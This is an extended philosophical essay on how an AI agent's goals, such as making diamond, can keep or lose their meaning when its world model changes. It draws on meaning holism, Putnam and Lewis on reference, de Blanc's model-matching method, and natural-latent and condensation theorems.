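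*Meaning holism* is the view that what a term means depends on its links to all, or very many, of a thinker's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the usual argument for it. Some of a word's inferential links belong to its meaning, and there is no principled way to separate these from the rest, so all of them must belong to it. "Squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a change in one word's meaning soon reaches all the others.

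Quine's doubts do not establish that every change of belief changes meanings. Every vote helps to decide an election, but the winner usually stays the same if one voter changes sides. In the same way, all of a chemist's beliefs might help to determine what "carbon" means without each change of belief producing a new meaning. To conclude that it does, holists must also assume that any change in what determines meanings changes the meanings. Jackman, in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, observes that defenders of holism assume this as often as its critics do, although the defenders don't have to.

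### Kuhn, Feyerabend and the list of planets

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that successive scientific theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. Part of their reason was that the meaning of a scientific term depends on the theory around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which applied to the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and to the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. An agent with the goal of visiting every planet would no longer have aimed to visit the Sun after switching from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's.

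Feyerabend's examples include "temperature", the term in de Blanc's original case of an ontological crisis. He claimed that the word expresses one concept in the older thermodynamics and another in the theory that explains heat by the motion of molecules, so no prediction of one theory can strictly contradict a prediction of the other. On this view, an agent with the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature could have a crisis when it replaces the older theory with the molecular one, long before it learns quantum mechanics.

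Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurability prevents scientists from comparing theories. As a graduate student, he found parts of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he realized that Aristotle's word for motion also covered growth and decay. He then understood the old concept without giving up his own. His later work limited the difficulty to small groups of terms that people define in terms of one another, so most of an agent's vocabulary would be unaffected.

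So an agent could perhaps recover its old goal as a historian would, by relearning its old language. This would help if the agent had forgotten what the chemists believed. But Kuhn also held that some statements of a new theory make no sense in the older vocabulary. If "a carbon atom with seven neutrons" is nonsense in the language of 1850, an agent that recovers the chemists' concept perfectly will still have no opinion about plan B.

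### When the words and the numbers stay the same

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to the sentence "there is a diamond in the vault". Any of these events could change how the agent behaves.

| Event | Value of the sentence afterwards | What the sentence expresses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hears that thieves have probably emptied the vault | 10 | The same as before |
| The agent decides that diamonds are hardly worth having | 1 | The same as before |
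| "Diamond" changes its role and now covers carbon-13 stones | 10 | Something new |

The table ignores shifts in the zero point. The news about thieves changes only the agent's beliefs, while the decision about diamonds changes what it considers good. When "diamond" changes its role, the agent's values drift but its list of sentences and numbers stays the same. A designer who inspected the list before and after would find nothing wrong. The agent might not notice either, because it would describe both its old and new goals as wanting diamonds.

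A strict holist can't easily separate a change of mind about what is good from a change of meaning. If practical reasoning is part of a concept's role, an agent that no longer wants diamonds reasons differently with "diamond" and so has a new concept. It can't conclude that the things it used to want are worthless, because it no longer has the concept under which it wanted them. Two people also couldn't disagree about whether diamonds are worth their price, since each would mean something different by "diamond".

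### Fodor and Lepore's objection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict holism implies that a person can't change her mind about whether dogs make good pets, because "dog" and "pet" change their meanings along with the belief. She also can't validly infer anything new, because once she accepts the conclusion, its terms no longer mean what they meant in the premises. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore regard consequences like these as reasons to reject holism.

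The objection also applies to plans. An agent wants diamond on Monday, learns on Tuesday what pressure turns graphite into diamond, and builds a press on Wednesday. If Tuesday's lesson gave it a new concept of diamond, the belief it acquired is not about what it wanted on Monday, so the agent could never learn how to get what it wanted.

Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but may go on helping the poor, now for the sake of the common good. Her reasons have changed, and so have many of the inferences she would draw about charity. A strict holist has to conclude that she has a new goal, even though she may give the same people the same food. Pärnpuu thinks ontology identification aims to keep a goal's effects in the world the same when the model changes, and the woman has succeeded by that standard.

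Strict holism is therefore of little use to the sceptic. If every new belief gave an agent new goals, adopting quantum mechanics would threaten its original goals no more than learning that the Seattle zoo has four elephants. The sceptic needs a milder view, on which a scientific revolution can change what a word means but an ordinary fact like this one can't.

### Which links count?

*Molecularists* hold that only some of a word's links belong to its meaning. If the chemists' concept of carbon required only that all carbon react alike, the discovery of isotopes barely changed it, and plan B is better. If it also required equal weight, and carbon-12 was the kind they had in mind, plan A is better. In either case, an agent that knew which links belonged to the meaning would have a stable goal and could choose between the plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers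 have grown more confident of finding a workable distinction between analytic and other statements, though this is still controversial.

A designer might try to avoid the dispute by marking some of the agent's sentences as definitions. Quine considered a similar proposal for artificial languages and objected that nothing distinguishes such "semantical rules" except the heading they appear under. In a machine the heading could matter, because the program could block changes to the sentences under it. But Quine also pointed out that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. AIXI-atomic keeps its belief in classical atoms this way. A fixed definition therefore protects a goal only if something in the world satisfies the definition.

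For Akeel Bilgrami, which of a concept's links to other beliefs matter depends on the situation. When someone offers sugar with coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet, so two people with very different beliefs about the sugar trade can share the concept for that purpose. Similarly, a chemist ordering a ring doesn't need a view about isotopes. But isotopes do matter in the choice between plan A and plan B, and there the old beliefs conflict.

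Eric Lormand suggests that a symbol could have several meanings at once, which might give holists some stability. Margolis and Laurence reply that several meanings are unstable for much the same reason as a single meaning.

### Is similar content good enough?

Block would rather ask how similar two meanings are than whether they are the same. He compares this to how decision theory replaced plain belief with degrees of belief. On this view, an agent whose concept of carbon changed slightly would still have roughly its old goal.

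Small changes can add up, though. Suppose each change of theory preserves 95 per cent of a concept's links. If the losses multiply, the share of the original links left after twenty changes is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

and it falls below half at the fourteenth change. Multiplying assumes that each change removes the same proportion of whatever original links remain. If every change instead affected links that no earlier change had touched, twenty changes would remove them all. If every change revised the same 5 per cent, 95 per cent would survive indefinitely. In between, suppose 70 per cent of the links never change and each new theory replaces a sixth of the others, which is 5 per cent of the total. About 71 per cent of the original links then survive twenty changes. Knowing that each theory resembles the one before it tells us very little about the long run unless we also know which beliefs are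 open to revision.

Some evidence about this comes from language models, which represent each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) built two small models and tracked how the models changed as more text was added. They distinguish changes in a word's position from changes in its relative distances from other words, and argue that only the second kind threatens communication. In one of their toy examples, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws" and 77 times near "bark", while "cat" occurs 48 times near "paws" and 4 times near "bark". If the text doubled and every count doubled with it, both words would move, but their relative distances would stay the same. They found that a word's stability was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it.

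This is encouraging for goals that use common words. But "diamond" could keep nearly all its neighbours while its application to pure carbon-13 stones changed, because people rarely write about such stones. A measure based on everyday use gives little weight to the cases plan B depends on.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity is in any case the wrong relation for explaining action. If an agent wants *P*, and believes it will not get *P* unless it does *Q*, it will normally try to do *Q*. This reasoning works only if *P* is the same in the desire and in the belief. In their example, manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to real ones as possible, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. Any two things are similar in some respect, but a preference can depend on a respect in which they differ.

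The percentage of links that two concepts share does not establish whether a goal has survived a change of theory. Two concepts of carbon could share 99 of their 100 links and differ only over whether a nucleus with seven neutrons counts as carbon. An agent with one concept could then find 1.2 × 10²⁴ carbon atoms in plan B, while an agent with the other finds none. Conversely, a Roman goldsmith and a modern physicist may share few beliefs about gold and still want the same ring.

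Calculating such figures is also a problem for a holist. To count "carbon burns" as a link that survived, we have to assume that "burns" kept its meaning, which a holist denies. Fodor and Lepore think similarity of meaning presupposes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace. Grindrod and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by comparing distances between words, since we can compare two patterns of distances without first matching the words' meanings.

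### Role inside, reference outside

Block's own theory gives meaning two components, a *narrow* one inside the head and a *wide* one that depends on what the person's words refer to. He imagines that his trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool. On Twin Earth, where pools contain a different liquid, his duplicate's trousers catch fire too. Both think "water puts out fires" and both jump in. Their shared narrow meaning explains why they act alike, although they are thinking about different liquids.

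Given this distinction, an agent's narrow concept of carbon can change with every new theory without changing its goal, as long as "carbon" keeps its reference. Two people can also disagree about diamonds, because the sentence they dispute has the same truth conditions for both. Premise 2 is true again if the agent's preference attaches to the wide content. But the agent then has to find out what "carbon" refers to, and the theories of reference did not settle the choice between plan A and plan B, so this reply to holism concedes premise 4 to the sceptic.

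It also leaves open how narrow meaning and reference fit together. Fodor and Lepore ask why something couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four. Even a smaller mismatch could make an agent fail at its goal, because its narrow concept determines what it does, while the reference determines whether it succeeds. An agent trying to make diamond could therefore fill the universe with something else that passed every test it knew how to apply.

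Robert Brandom ties meaning to the inferences people should draw rather than the ones they actually draw. This makes meaning much more stable, since what people ought to infer about gold's atomic number has stayed the same over the centuries even as their actual inferences changed. But to use this account, an agent would have to know whether it ought to infer "this is carbon" from "this nucleus has six protons and seven neutrons", which is the question it started with.

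### Words for what is better

Words like "better" and "ought" may be easier to carry from one theory to another than "diamond", because their main role is to guide choices. In *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood proposes a rule for "better" under which anyone who accepts that one act is a better thing for her to do than another is committed to preferring the first. He takes "better" to refer to whatever relation makes this rule valid, so that a person who starts from a true judgement and follows the rule forms a correct preference.

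The rule does not mention atoms or planets, and an agent could replace its whole physics without revising it. "Better" is therefore the molecularist's best example, because there are strong grounds for thinking that one link fixes its meaning, and discoveries about matter give nobody a reason to drop that link. If the chemists had told the agent to do whatever was better, premise 2 would have been safe.

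However, they would have lost much guidance. Two agents can share the rule and prefer opposite plans, so which plan is better depends on what makes a preference correct. If a diamond maker's preferences are correct when they serve its goal, "better" amounts to "more diamond" and the agent still has to decide which isotopes count. If some independent standard makes them correct, the agent may conclude that it shouldn't make diamonds at all. Many words for things people value, such as "health" and "kindness", also seem to mix evaluation with description, and new theories in medicine or psychology could still change what they cover.

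Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, *Moral Twin Earth*, against Richard Boyd's view that moral words refer to whatever properties regulate their use, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Suppose that on Earth, the property of producing the most welfare regulates the use of "right". On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to guide their choices, but obedience to certain duties regulates their use of it. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one. An Earthling says this would be right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it wouldn't. On Boyd's view, the two are talking about different properties, so both could be correct. Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers clearly disagree, whereas nobody thinks the inhabitants of Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth disagree about the chemistry of water.

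This supports Wedgwood against Boyd, since the two communities share the practical role. It also raises a problem for Wedgwood, because if the communities disagree, at least one of them often misapplies "right", and we can't tell which from the role they share. Matti Eklund asks whether two words could have the same practical role but different references. If so, the reference of an agent's word "better" could change while the word guided the agent's choices exactly as before. If not, an agent that used "better" for "more diamond" would be mistaken about the same thing people argue about in ethics. Janice Dowell doubts that such thought experiments prove much, because competence with our own words gives us no special insight into what imaginary people mean by theirs.

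### Keeping to the same subject

In *Normative Concepts: A Connectedness Model* (2014), Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter argue that two uses of a word can share a meaning without having similar roles. A chemist who remembers thinking about carbon yesterday takes herself to be thinking about the same thing today, without comparing the two concepts. Similarly, people who learn a word from one another treat its uses as being about one topic. On the Schroeters' account, these connections join the uses into a single practice, and the uses share a meaning as long as one interpretation makes reasonable sense of them all.

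This seems the best defence of premise 2 against holism. The practice may keep 36 per cent of its original beliefs, or fewer, and still have the same subject. On this account, the agent also considers what the practice was for. If the chemists wanted diamond for cutting tools, a carbon-13 stone would serve them about as well as any other, which is a reason to count it as diamond and choose plan B. If they wanted stones made of identical atoms as a standard of weight, they had a reason to be stricter. Another advantage is that the discovery of isotopes barely affects words like "cut" and "tool".

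A name can come to refer to something else even when people never stop using it. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which came from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it, and later speakers ended up using it to refer to the island. The Schroeters can reply that no single interpretation fits both the early and the late uses. But each speaker thought he was continuing an existing practice, so an agent's impression that it has always pursued the same goal is weak evidence that it has.

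Philosophers who try to improve concepts argue about the same thing. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, imagines following a map to a coffee shop in Amsterdam and finding a place that sells marijuana. The map may be wrong, or she may have been wrong about what she was looking for. She calls it *epistemic amelioration* when people come to better understand what a concept already covers, and *semantic amelioration* when they change what it covers. For example, "lunch" once meant a light meal at any hour, and the legal concept of marriage changed to include same-sex couples.

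Critics object that a concept can't change what it covers and remain the same concept. If people change what "dog" covers, they have kept the word but adopted a new concept. Haslanger replies that a concept's function can justify treating the change as an improvement of the old concept, at least for certain social concepts such as marriage. That may be reasonable when a society revises its laws and the people affected can object, but an agent revising its own goal might have nobody to correct it.

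An agent that can't tell whether it is refining its concept or replacing it should be more willing to narrow the concept than to widen it. Suppose "carbon" always covered any nucleus with six protons, and the agent wrongly narrows it to carbon-12. It then chooses plan A and makes diamond containing 1.0 × 10²⁴ carbon atoms instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴, a loss of one-sixth. If "carbon" always meant carbon-12 and the agent wrongly widens it, the agent chooses plan B and makes no diamond at all. If each of twenty narrowings ruled out 5 per cent of the remaining ways to make diamond, only 36 per cent would be left, but all of them would still produce diamond under the agent's original concept.

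## Can the structure of the world settle what a term refers to?

Samples, definitions and speakers' habits all left some doubt about whether "carbon" covers carbon-13. The structure of the world might remove that doubt. If nature is already divided into kinds, a word might refer to the kind that best matches its use, even if speakers never noticed where that kind ends. And if an old and a new theory describe the same world, their states may be connected in similar enough patterns for an agent to match them up. But Hilary Putnam's permutation argument suggests that such patterns are never enough to settle what a term refers to.

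### Shuffling three objects

Suppose the world contains only a diamond, a pencil and a brass lamp, which a small language names "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma". We can reinterpret the language by replacing the diamond with the pencil, the pencil with the lamp and the lamp with the diamond in everything its words refer to.

| Word | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | The diamond | The pencil |
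| "Beta" | The pencil | The lamp |
| "Gamma" | The lamp | The diamond |
| "is a diamond" | The diamond | The pencil |
| "contains carbon" | The diamond and the pencil | The pencil and the lamp |
| "scratches" | The diamond to the lamp | The pencil to the diamond |

"Alpha is a diamond" is still true, because "Alpha" now refers to the pencil and "is a diamond" now applies to the pencil. "Gamma contains carbon" is still false. Every other sentence of the language, including "Alpha scratches Gamma" and "every diamond contains carbon", also keeps its truth value, because the same shuffle applies to every name and predicate. Three objects allow five shuffles of this kind, and ten objects allow more than 3.6 million.

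One can also shuffle which objects the words refer to in every possible world, in a way that keeps each sentence true in exactly the same worlds. So knowing which sentences are true, or would be true in other circumstances, is not enough to work out what their words refer to.

This is not yet a problem for an agent that makes diamond. "Plan B makes more diamond than plan A" has the same truth value under any shuffle, so an agent that knew the truth value could choose a plan without knowing what each word refers to. But the chemists' theory never assigned this sentence a truth value, and the agent has some freedom in assigning one.

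Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, shows how large that freedom could be. His method defines new terms using words speakers already understand, as when a detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. Suppose speakers instead tried to define their *whole* vocabulary at once, by letting their words refer to whatever makes their total theory true. If the theory is consistent and there are enough things in the world, some choice of referents will make it true, and normally countless choices will. An agent that interpreted the chemists by this rule would never find them wrong about anything. It could take "carbon atom" to refer to electrons, as long as it reinterpreted the other words so that the old textbook came out true.

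Lewis thinks it incredible that a consistent theory could hardly ever be false. He concludes that something other than the theory must limit what its words refer to.

### Kinds that attract words

Lewis's own candidate, adapted from a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, is that some classes of things are more *eligible* to be referred to than others. Most classes are arbitrary collections, such as the one containing a sparrow, a left shoe and the coffee in a cup. A few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis ranks the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the grue things. "Grue" is a philosopher's invented word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

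The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones in physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in terms of these fundamental ones. The correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making the speakers' theory true and giving their words eligible referents. A definition of cats in terms of charge would be extremely long, but "cat" can still refer to cats because no simpler class fits what people say about them. Philosophers now call this view *reference magnetism*, since natural kinds seem to attract words.

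Putnam anticipated such proposals. He objected that if speakers add "our words refer to eligible things" to their theory, they only add more theory, and "refer" and "eligible" can be reinterpreted along with everything else. Lewis answers that words must actually refer to eligible things, whether or not anyone has a theory about it. The constraint is not merely that the added sentence must be true on some interpretation. He admits that a sceptic can never lose the argument, because the sceptic can always ask what the words in this answer refer to, but he holds that "winning disputations" is a separate matter from truth.

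An agent's designers would have to make its procedure for assigning referents favour natural kinds, which would require a measure of how natural a kind is. Adding the sentence "carbon is a natural kind" to the agent's beliefs would not be enough, because that sentence would need to be interpreted too.

Putnam also complained that talk of elite classes was "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover special properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism", because Lewis holds both that classes are real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones. This is a lot of metaphysics to accept, but some of it seems hard to avoid even apart from reference, because an agent that didn't favor green over grue couldn't learn from experience.

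Lewis's theory handles wild reinterpretations like the one in the table well, but it does less well with isotopes, where his two ways of judging eligibility seem to conflict. Carbon can be defined as any nucleus with six units of charge, which uses one fundamental property, while a definition of carbon-12 must also mention mass or neutrons. If shorter definitions make better referents, "carbon" covers both isotopes and the agent should choose plan B, the larger pile of carbon-13 diamond. But Lewis also ranks silver above metal, presumably because pieces of silver have more in common with one another than pieces of metal do. By that standard, carbon-12 is the better referent because undisturbed carbon-12 nuclei are exactly alike, so the agent should choose plan A.

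Lewis would probably not have been surprised. He accepts Hartry Field's conclusion that Newton's "mass" had two equally good referents, and he expects some mild indeterminacy to remain because the balance between truth and eligibility is vague. He also says that it would be better to start from people's thoughts than from their words, but that this "would relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". The sceptic makes the same complaint about propositions, but Lewis thought that eligibility could solve the problem for thoughts too.

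### Matching two models of a corridor

Even Putnam observes, in *Realism and Reason*, that earlier theories are very often limiting cases of later ones, so we can regard their terms as keeping their reference through most changes of theory. De Blanc tried to calculate this kind of resemblance between theories.

His models are ordinary world models with a finite number of hidden states. The old and new models may have different states, but they share actions and sensor readings.

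The agent looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state *n* a probability distribution over the old states *o*. The new utility function is then

*U*′(*n*) = Σ φ(*o* | *n*) × *U*(*o*), summed over every old state *o*.

To find φ, the agent also needs a map ψ in the other direction. The pair is a good one if each model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into old ones, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The agent chooses the maps that minimize

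Σ *D*(*T*₁ ‖ ψ*T*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁ψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

Here *D* is the divergence, *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the old and new probabilities of moving between states after a given action, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the old and new probabilities of each reading. Both sums run over all actions.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which the four old squares were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4.

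| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if only the right end counts | Value if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. He adds that an agent can translate from one model to the other and back and end up nearly where it started. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

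Putnam's shuffle doesn't defeat the method, although de Blanc deliberately ignores how the states are labelled. If the agent swapped the two ends of the corridor in its map, moving left would take it the wrong way and its readings would be wrong. The actions and readings constrain the map, so the method relies on the agent's contact with the world as well as on the structure of its models. It can't distinguish two states that would never affect what the agent observes, so it might not help an agent that wanted diamond in a vault nobody would ever open.

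### Objections to the corridor method

One objection is that scientists rarely have to search for such a map, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests one. For example, special relativity replaced unlimited speeds with speeds below that of light, but it also included a rule for combining velocities that shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones. An agent that considered only the structure of the two models would discard this information.

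Another objection is that the agent's goal may be too coarse for the new model. Suppose the agent wants to be as far right as possible, and each old square turns out to be ten smaller ones. If all ten map to the same old square, they get the same value, and the agent has no reason to walk to the far end of the last group. A map that uses probabilities can smooth out the steps, as it does for the middle square in the table, but de Blanc's criterion isn't designed to produce smoothness. Many utility functions over the small squares have the right average for each old square, just as many values for the two kinds of diamond fitted Jeffrey's averaging rule. To choose among them, the agent would need a further preference for smooth or simple goals, which its designers would have to supply.

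*Extension & Universality* proposes testing any such map by whether the best decision before the change of model remains the best afterwards. It conjectures, but doesn't prove, that maps chosen by minimizing divergence pass this test, and acknowledges that the conjecture still needs a precise statement.

The method can also reach its answers for strange reasons. Suppose the chemists' model includes diamond, which burns and is light for its size, and sapphire, which doesn't burn and is heavy for its size. A carbon-13 diamond burns but is about 8 per cent denser than an ordinary one, so suppose the balance registers it as heavy. Suppose too that the balance is wrong one time in 100 and the burning test one time in 1,000. Treating the new stone as diamond then adds about 6.5 bits to the part of the sum that compares readings, and treating it as sapphire adds about 9.9, so the agent maps it almost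 entirely to diamond. If the error rates were swapped, it would map the stone almost entirely to sapphire. Whether weight or chemical behaviour matters more to being diamond would therefore depend on which instrument was more reliable. If neither instrument ever made mistakes, the old model would assign zero probability to a heavy stone that burns, and the sum would be infinite for every possible map.

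De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He wanted to start a discussion of ontological crises and hoped others would find a better method.

### Variables that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell ask which variables in the old model are sure to be recoverable from *any* new model that meets certain conditions, rather than comparing two given models. These variables are *latent*, meaning that they explain observations in a model but are not directly observed. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, what people care about depends on latent variables in their own world models, not on low-level states of the entire universe. On this view, a chemist's desire for diamond is about a latent variable in her model.

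Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The theorem uses three conditions.

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the latent variable, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂, or the reverse.
- *Redundancy*: one can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

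A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately one. Redundancy holds because any fair-sized portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. The detailed motions of molecules in two well-separated portions are almost independent once the temperature is known, so mediation holds too.

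The main step in the proof is that a variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Let *M* be the mediator and *R* the redundant variable. Since one can work out *R* from either observation, there are functions *f* and *g* such that

*R* = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂).

For any fixed value of *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and independent variables can always be equal only if each is constant. *R* therefore has only one value for each value of *M*, which makes it a function of *M*.

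Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both their latent variables satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice has this guarantee. Bob may use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about it from *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁. Bob may also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy. If Bob's latent is also natural, each of them can work out the other's latent from their own.

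The result also covers approximate cases. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, knowing the bias would leave her with an average of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

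This is progress on de Blanc's original example, the agent with a goal about temperature. If quantum mechanics makes the same predictions as the old model about two portions of a gas, and its variables explain everything the portions have in common, those variables must determine the temperature, at least approximately. The agent can then recover its goal without finding anything like a classical atom in the new theory. The agent doesn't need Lewis's metaphysics either, since the theorem is about probabilities.

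### When no natural latent exists

Many related observations have no natural latent between them. Suppose two witnesses each report whether a ring was stolen, each says yes half the time, and they agree in nine cases out of ten. Every combination of answers sometimes occurs, so a constant is the only thing one can always work out from either report alone, and it doesn't explain why the witnesses tend to agree. Using a constant as the latent leaves a mediation error of about 0.53 bits. Using the first witness's report removes that error but leaves a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits.

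Some terms are also poor candidates for natural latents, even where natural latents exist. Whether a vault with two boxes contains an even number of diamonds depends on both boxes, and usually can't be worked out from one. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell raises this difficulty about information that is present only in several parts taken together. The total amount of diamond in the world is similar. The theorem might help the agent recover the kind, diamond, but the agent would still have to search everywhere to measure the total.

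### When the new theory predicts something different

New theories usually replace old ones because they make better predictions, so the requirement of exact agreement is a serious limitation. Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* illustrates this with a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of roughly one in 2⁵⁰.

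The whole message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent, while an empty variable is very nearly one for the second, because there is almost nothing to explain. Their latents differ by a million bits, yet about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent round to the other's view. Someone wondering whether a coin has two heads would get that much evidence from seeing fifty heads in a row.

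The post suggests building the latents differently, by redrawing each observation at random from its distribution given the others. In the example, the new latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the channel differs by only about 100. A bound added later covers other cases but weakens as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubts that the original behaviour is a fault, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain. That seems right as a description of science, but an ontological crisis is just such a change, so the agent would lose the guarantee when it most needed it.

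An agent could prepare by considering several theories before it knows which is true. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, a variable that is robustly natural over a mixture of probability distributions is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. A goal defined by such a variable would still apply whichever of those theories turned out to be correct. However, the chemists in 1850 could not have included nuclear physics in the mixture.

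### Natural latents and the two plans

We can apply the theorem to "carbon" by taking the two observations to be tests on two chips from the same stone. Whether the theorem supports one of the plans depends on which tests and stones the agent includes.

Suppose the tests measure both chemical reactions and weight, and all the stones are natural. The chemists' predictions are then very nearly right, and the new theory's variables, the numbers of protons and neutrons, determine whether each stone is carbon in the old sense. But the theorem establishes this only for stones that have some chance of turning up. If pure carbon-13 stones never occur in the sample, the theorem is equally consistent with a function that counts them as carbon and one that doesn't. If they occur very rarely, the two functions differ too little for the theorem's approximate version to rule out either.

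If the agent adds many pure carbon-13 stones to the sample, the old and new theories predict different weights for them, and the condition of agreement fails. The agent could restore agreement by ignoring weight and testing only reactions. The chips would then have a natural latent close to the number of protons, and plan B would be better. This is a respectable argument for plan B, but it depends on the agent already having decided that reactions matter to being carbon and weight does not.

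### Sorting information into notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, from 2025, allows many latent variables at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If differential equations have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects, a clerk needs to bring only one copy to a visitor who asks about both.

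Eisenstat proved that if two ways of organizing the same information both come close to the theoretical minimum, they must approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The more general theorem is useful because real concepts come in layers. A cluster of data points may belong to a larger group of clusters, and condensation can give each level its own variable.

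Condensation has limits too. Demski notes that some information can't be organized anywhere near the minimum, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get answers. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and describes cases where concepts don't match one to one. For example, a record of a random walk, in which something moves a step up or down at each moment, can be summarized by its position at a few chosen times. Two people who choose different times will have different variables. Each variable in one summary still depends mostly on a few variables in the other, so the two people can translate between their summaries, but not by matching variables one to one.

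Demski points out in *Condensation and Relevance* that condensation and natural latents both assume that the agents share a few "given" variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. They then derive more shared concepts. The detective's new name worked in much the same way, since it got its reference from English words that already referred to things. For a diamond maker, the shared variables could be the results of tests that it understood both before and after the discovery of isotopes.

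If those tests cover reactions and weight, a well-organized agent would keep one notebook about protons, tagged with both reactions and weight, and another about neutrons, tagged only with weight. A physicist and a machine could each arrive at this arrangement independently. They could then agree about every stone in both piles and still disagree about whether the chemists' "carbon" referred to what the proton notebook describes or to what the two notebooks describe together.

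## Can meaning and preference be worked out together?

Most attempts to settle what the chemists meant by "carbon" start by assuming that we know their beliefs and desires. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, denies that we can start there. We usually learn exactly what a person believes or wants by understanding what she says, so an interpreter who doesn't know what her words mean can't yet know her beliefs and desires either. In papers of 1980, 1985 and 1990, he developed a *unified theory* for working out meanings, beliefs and desires together, based on Jeffrey's decision theory.

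### Three unknowns

A person who bets on rain may think rain is likely, or she may just want the prize very much. Similarly, whether she holds the sentence "it is raining" true depends on what she takes it to mean and on what she believes about the weather. An interpreter who assumes a different meaning will need a different belief to explain why she holds the sentence true.

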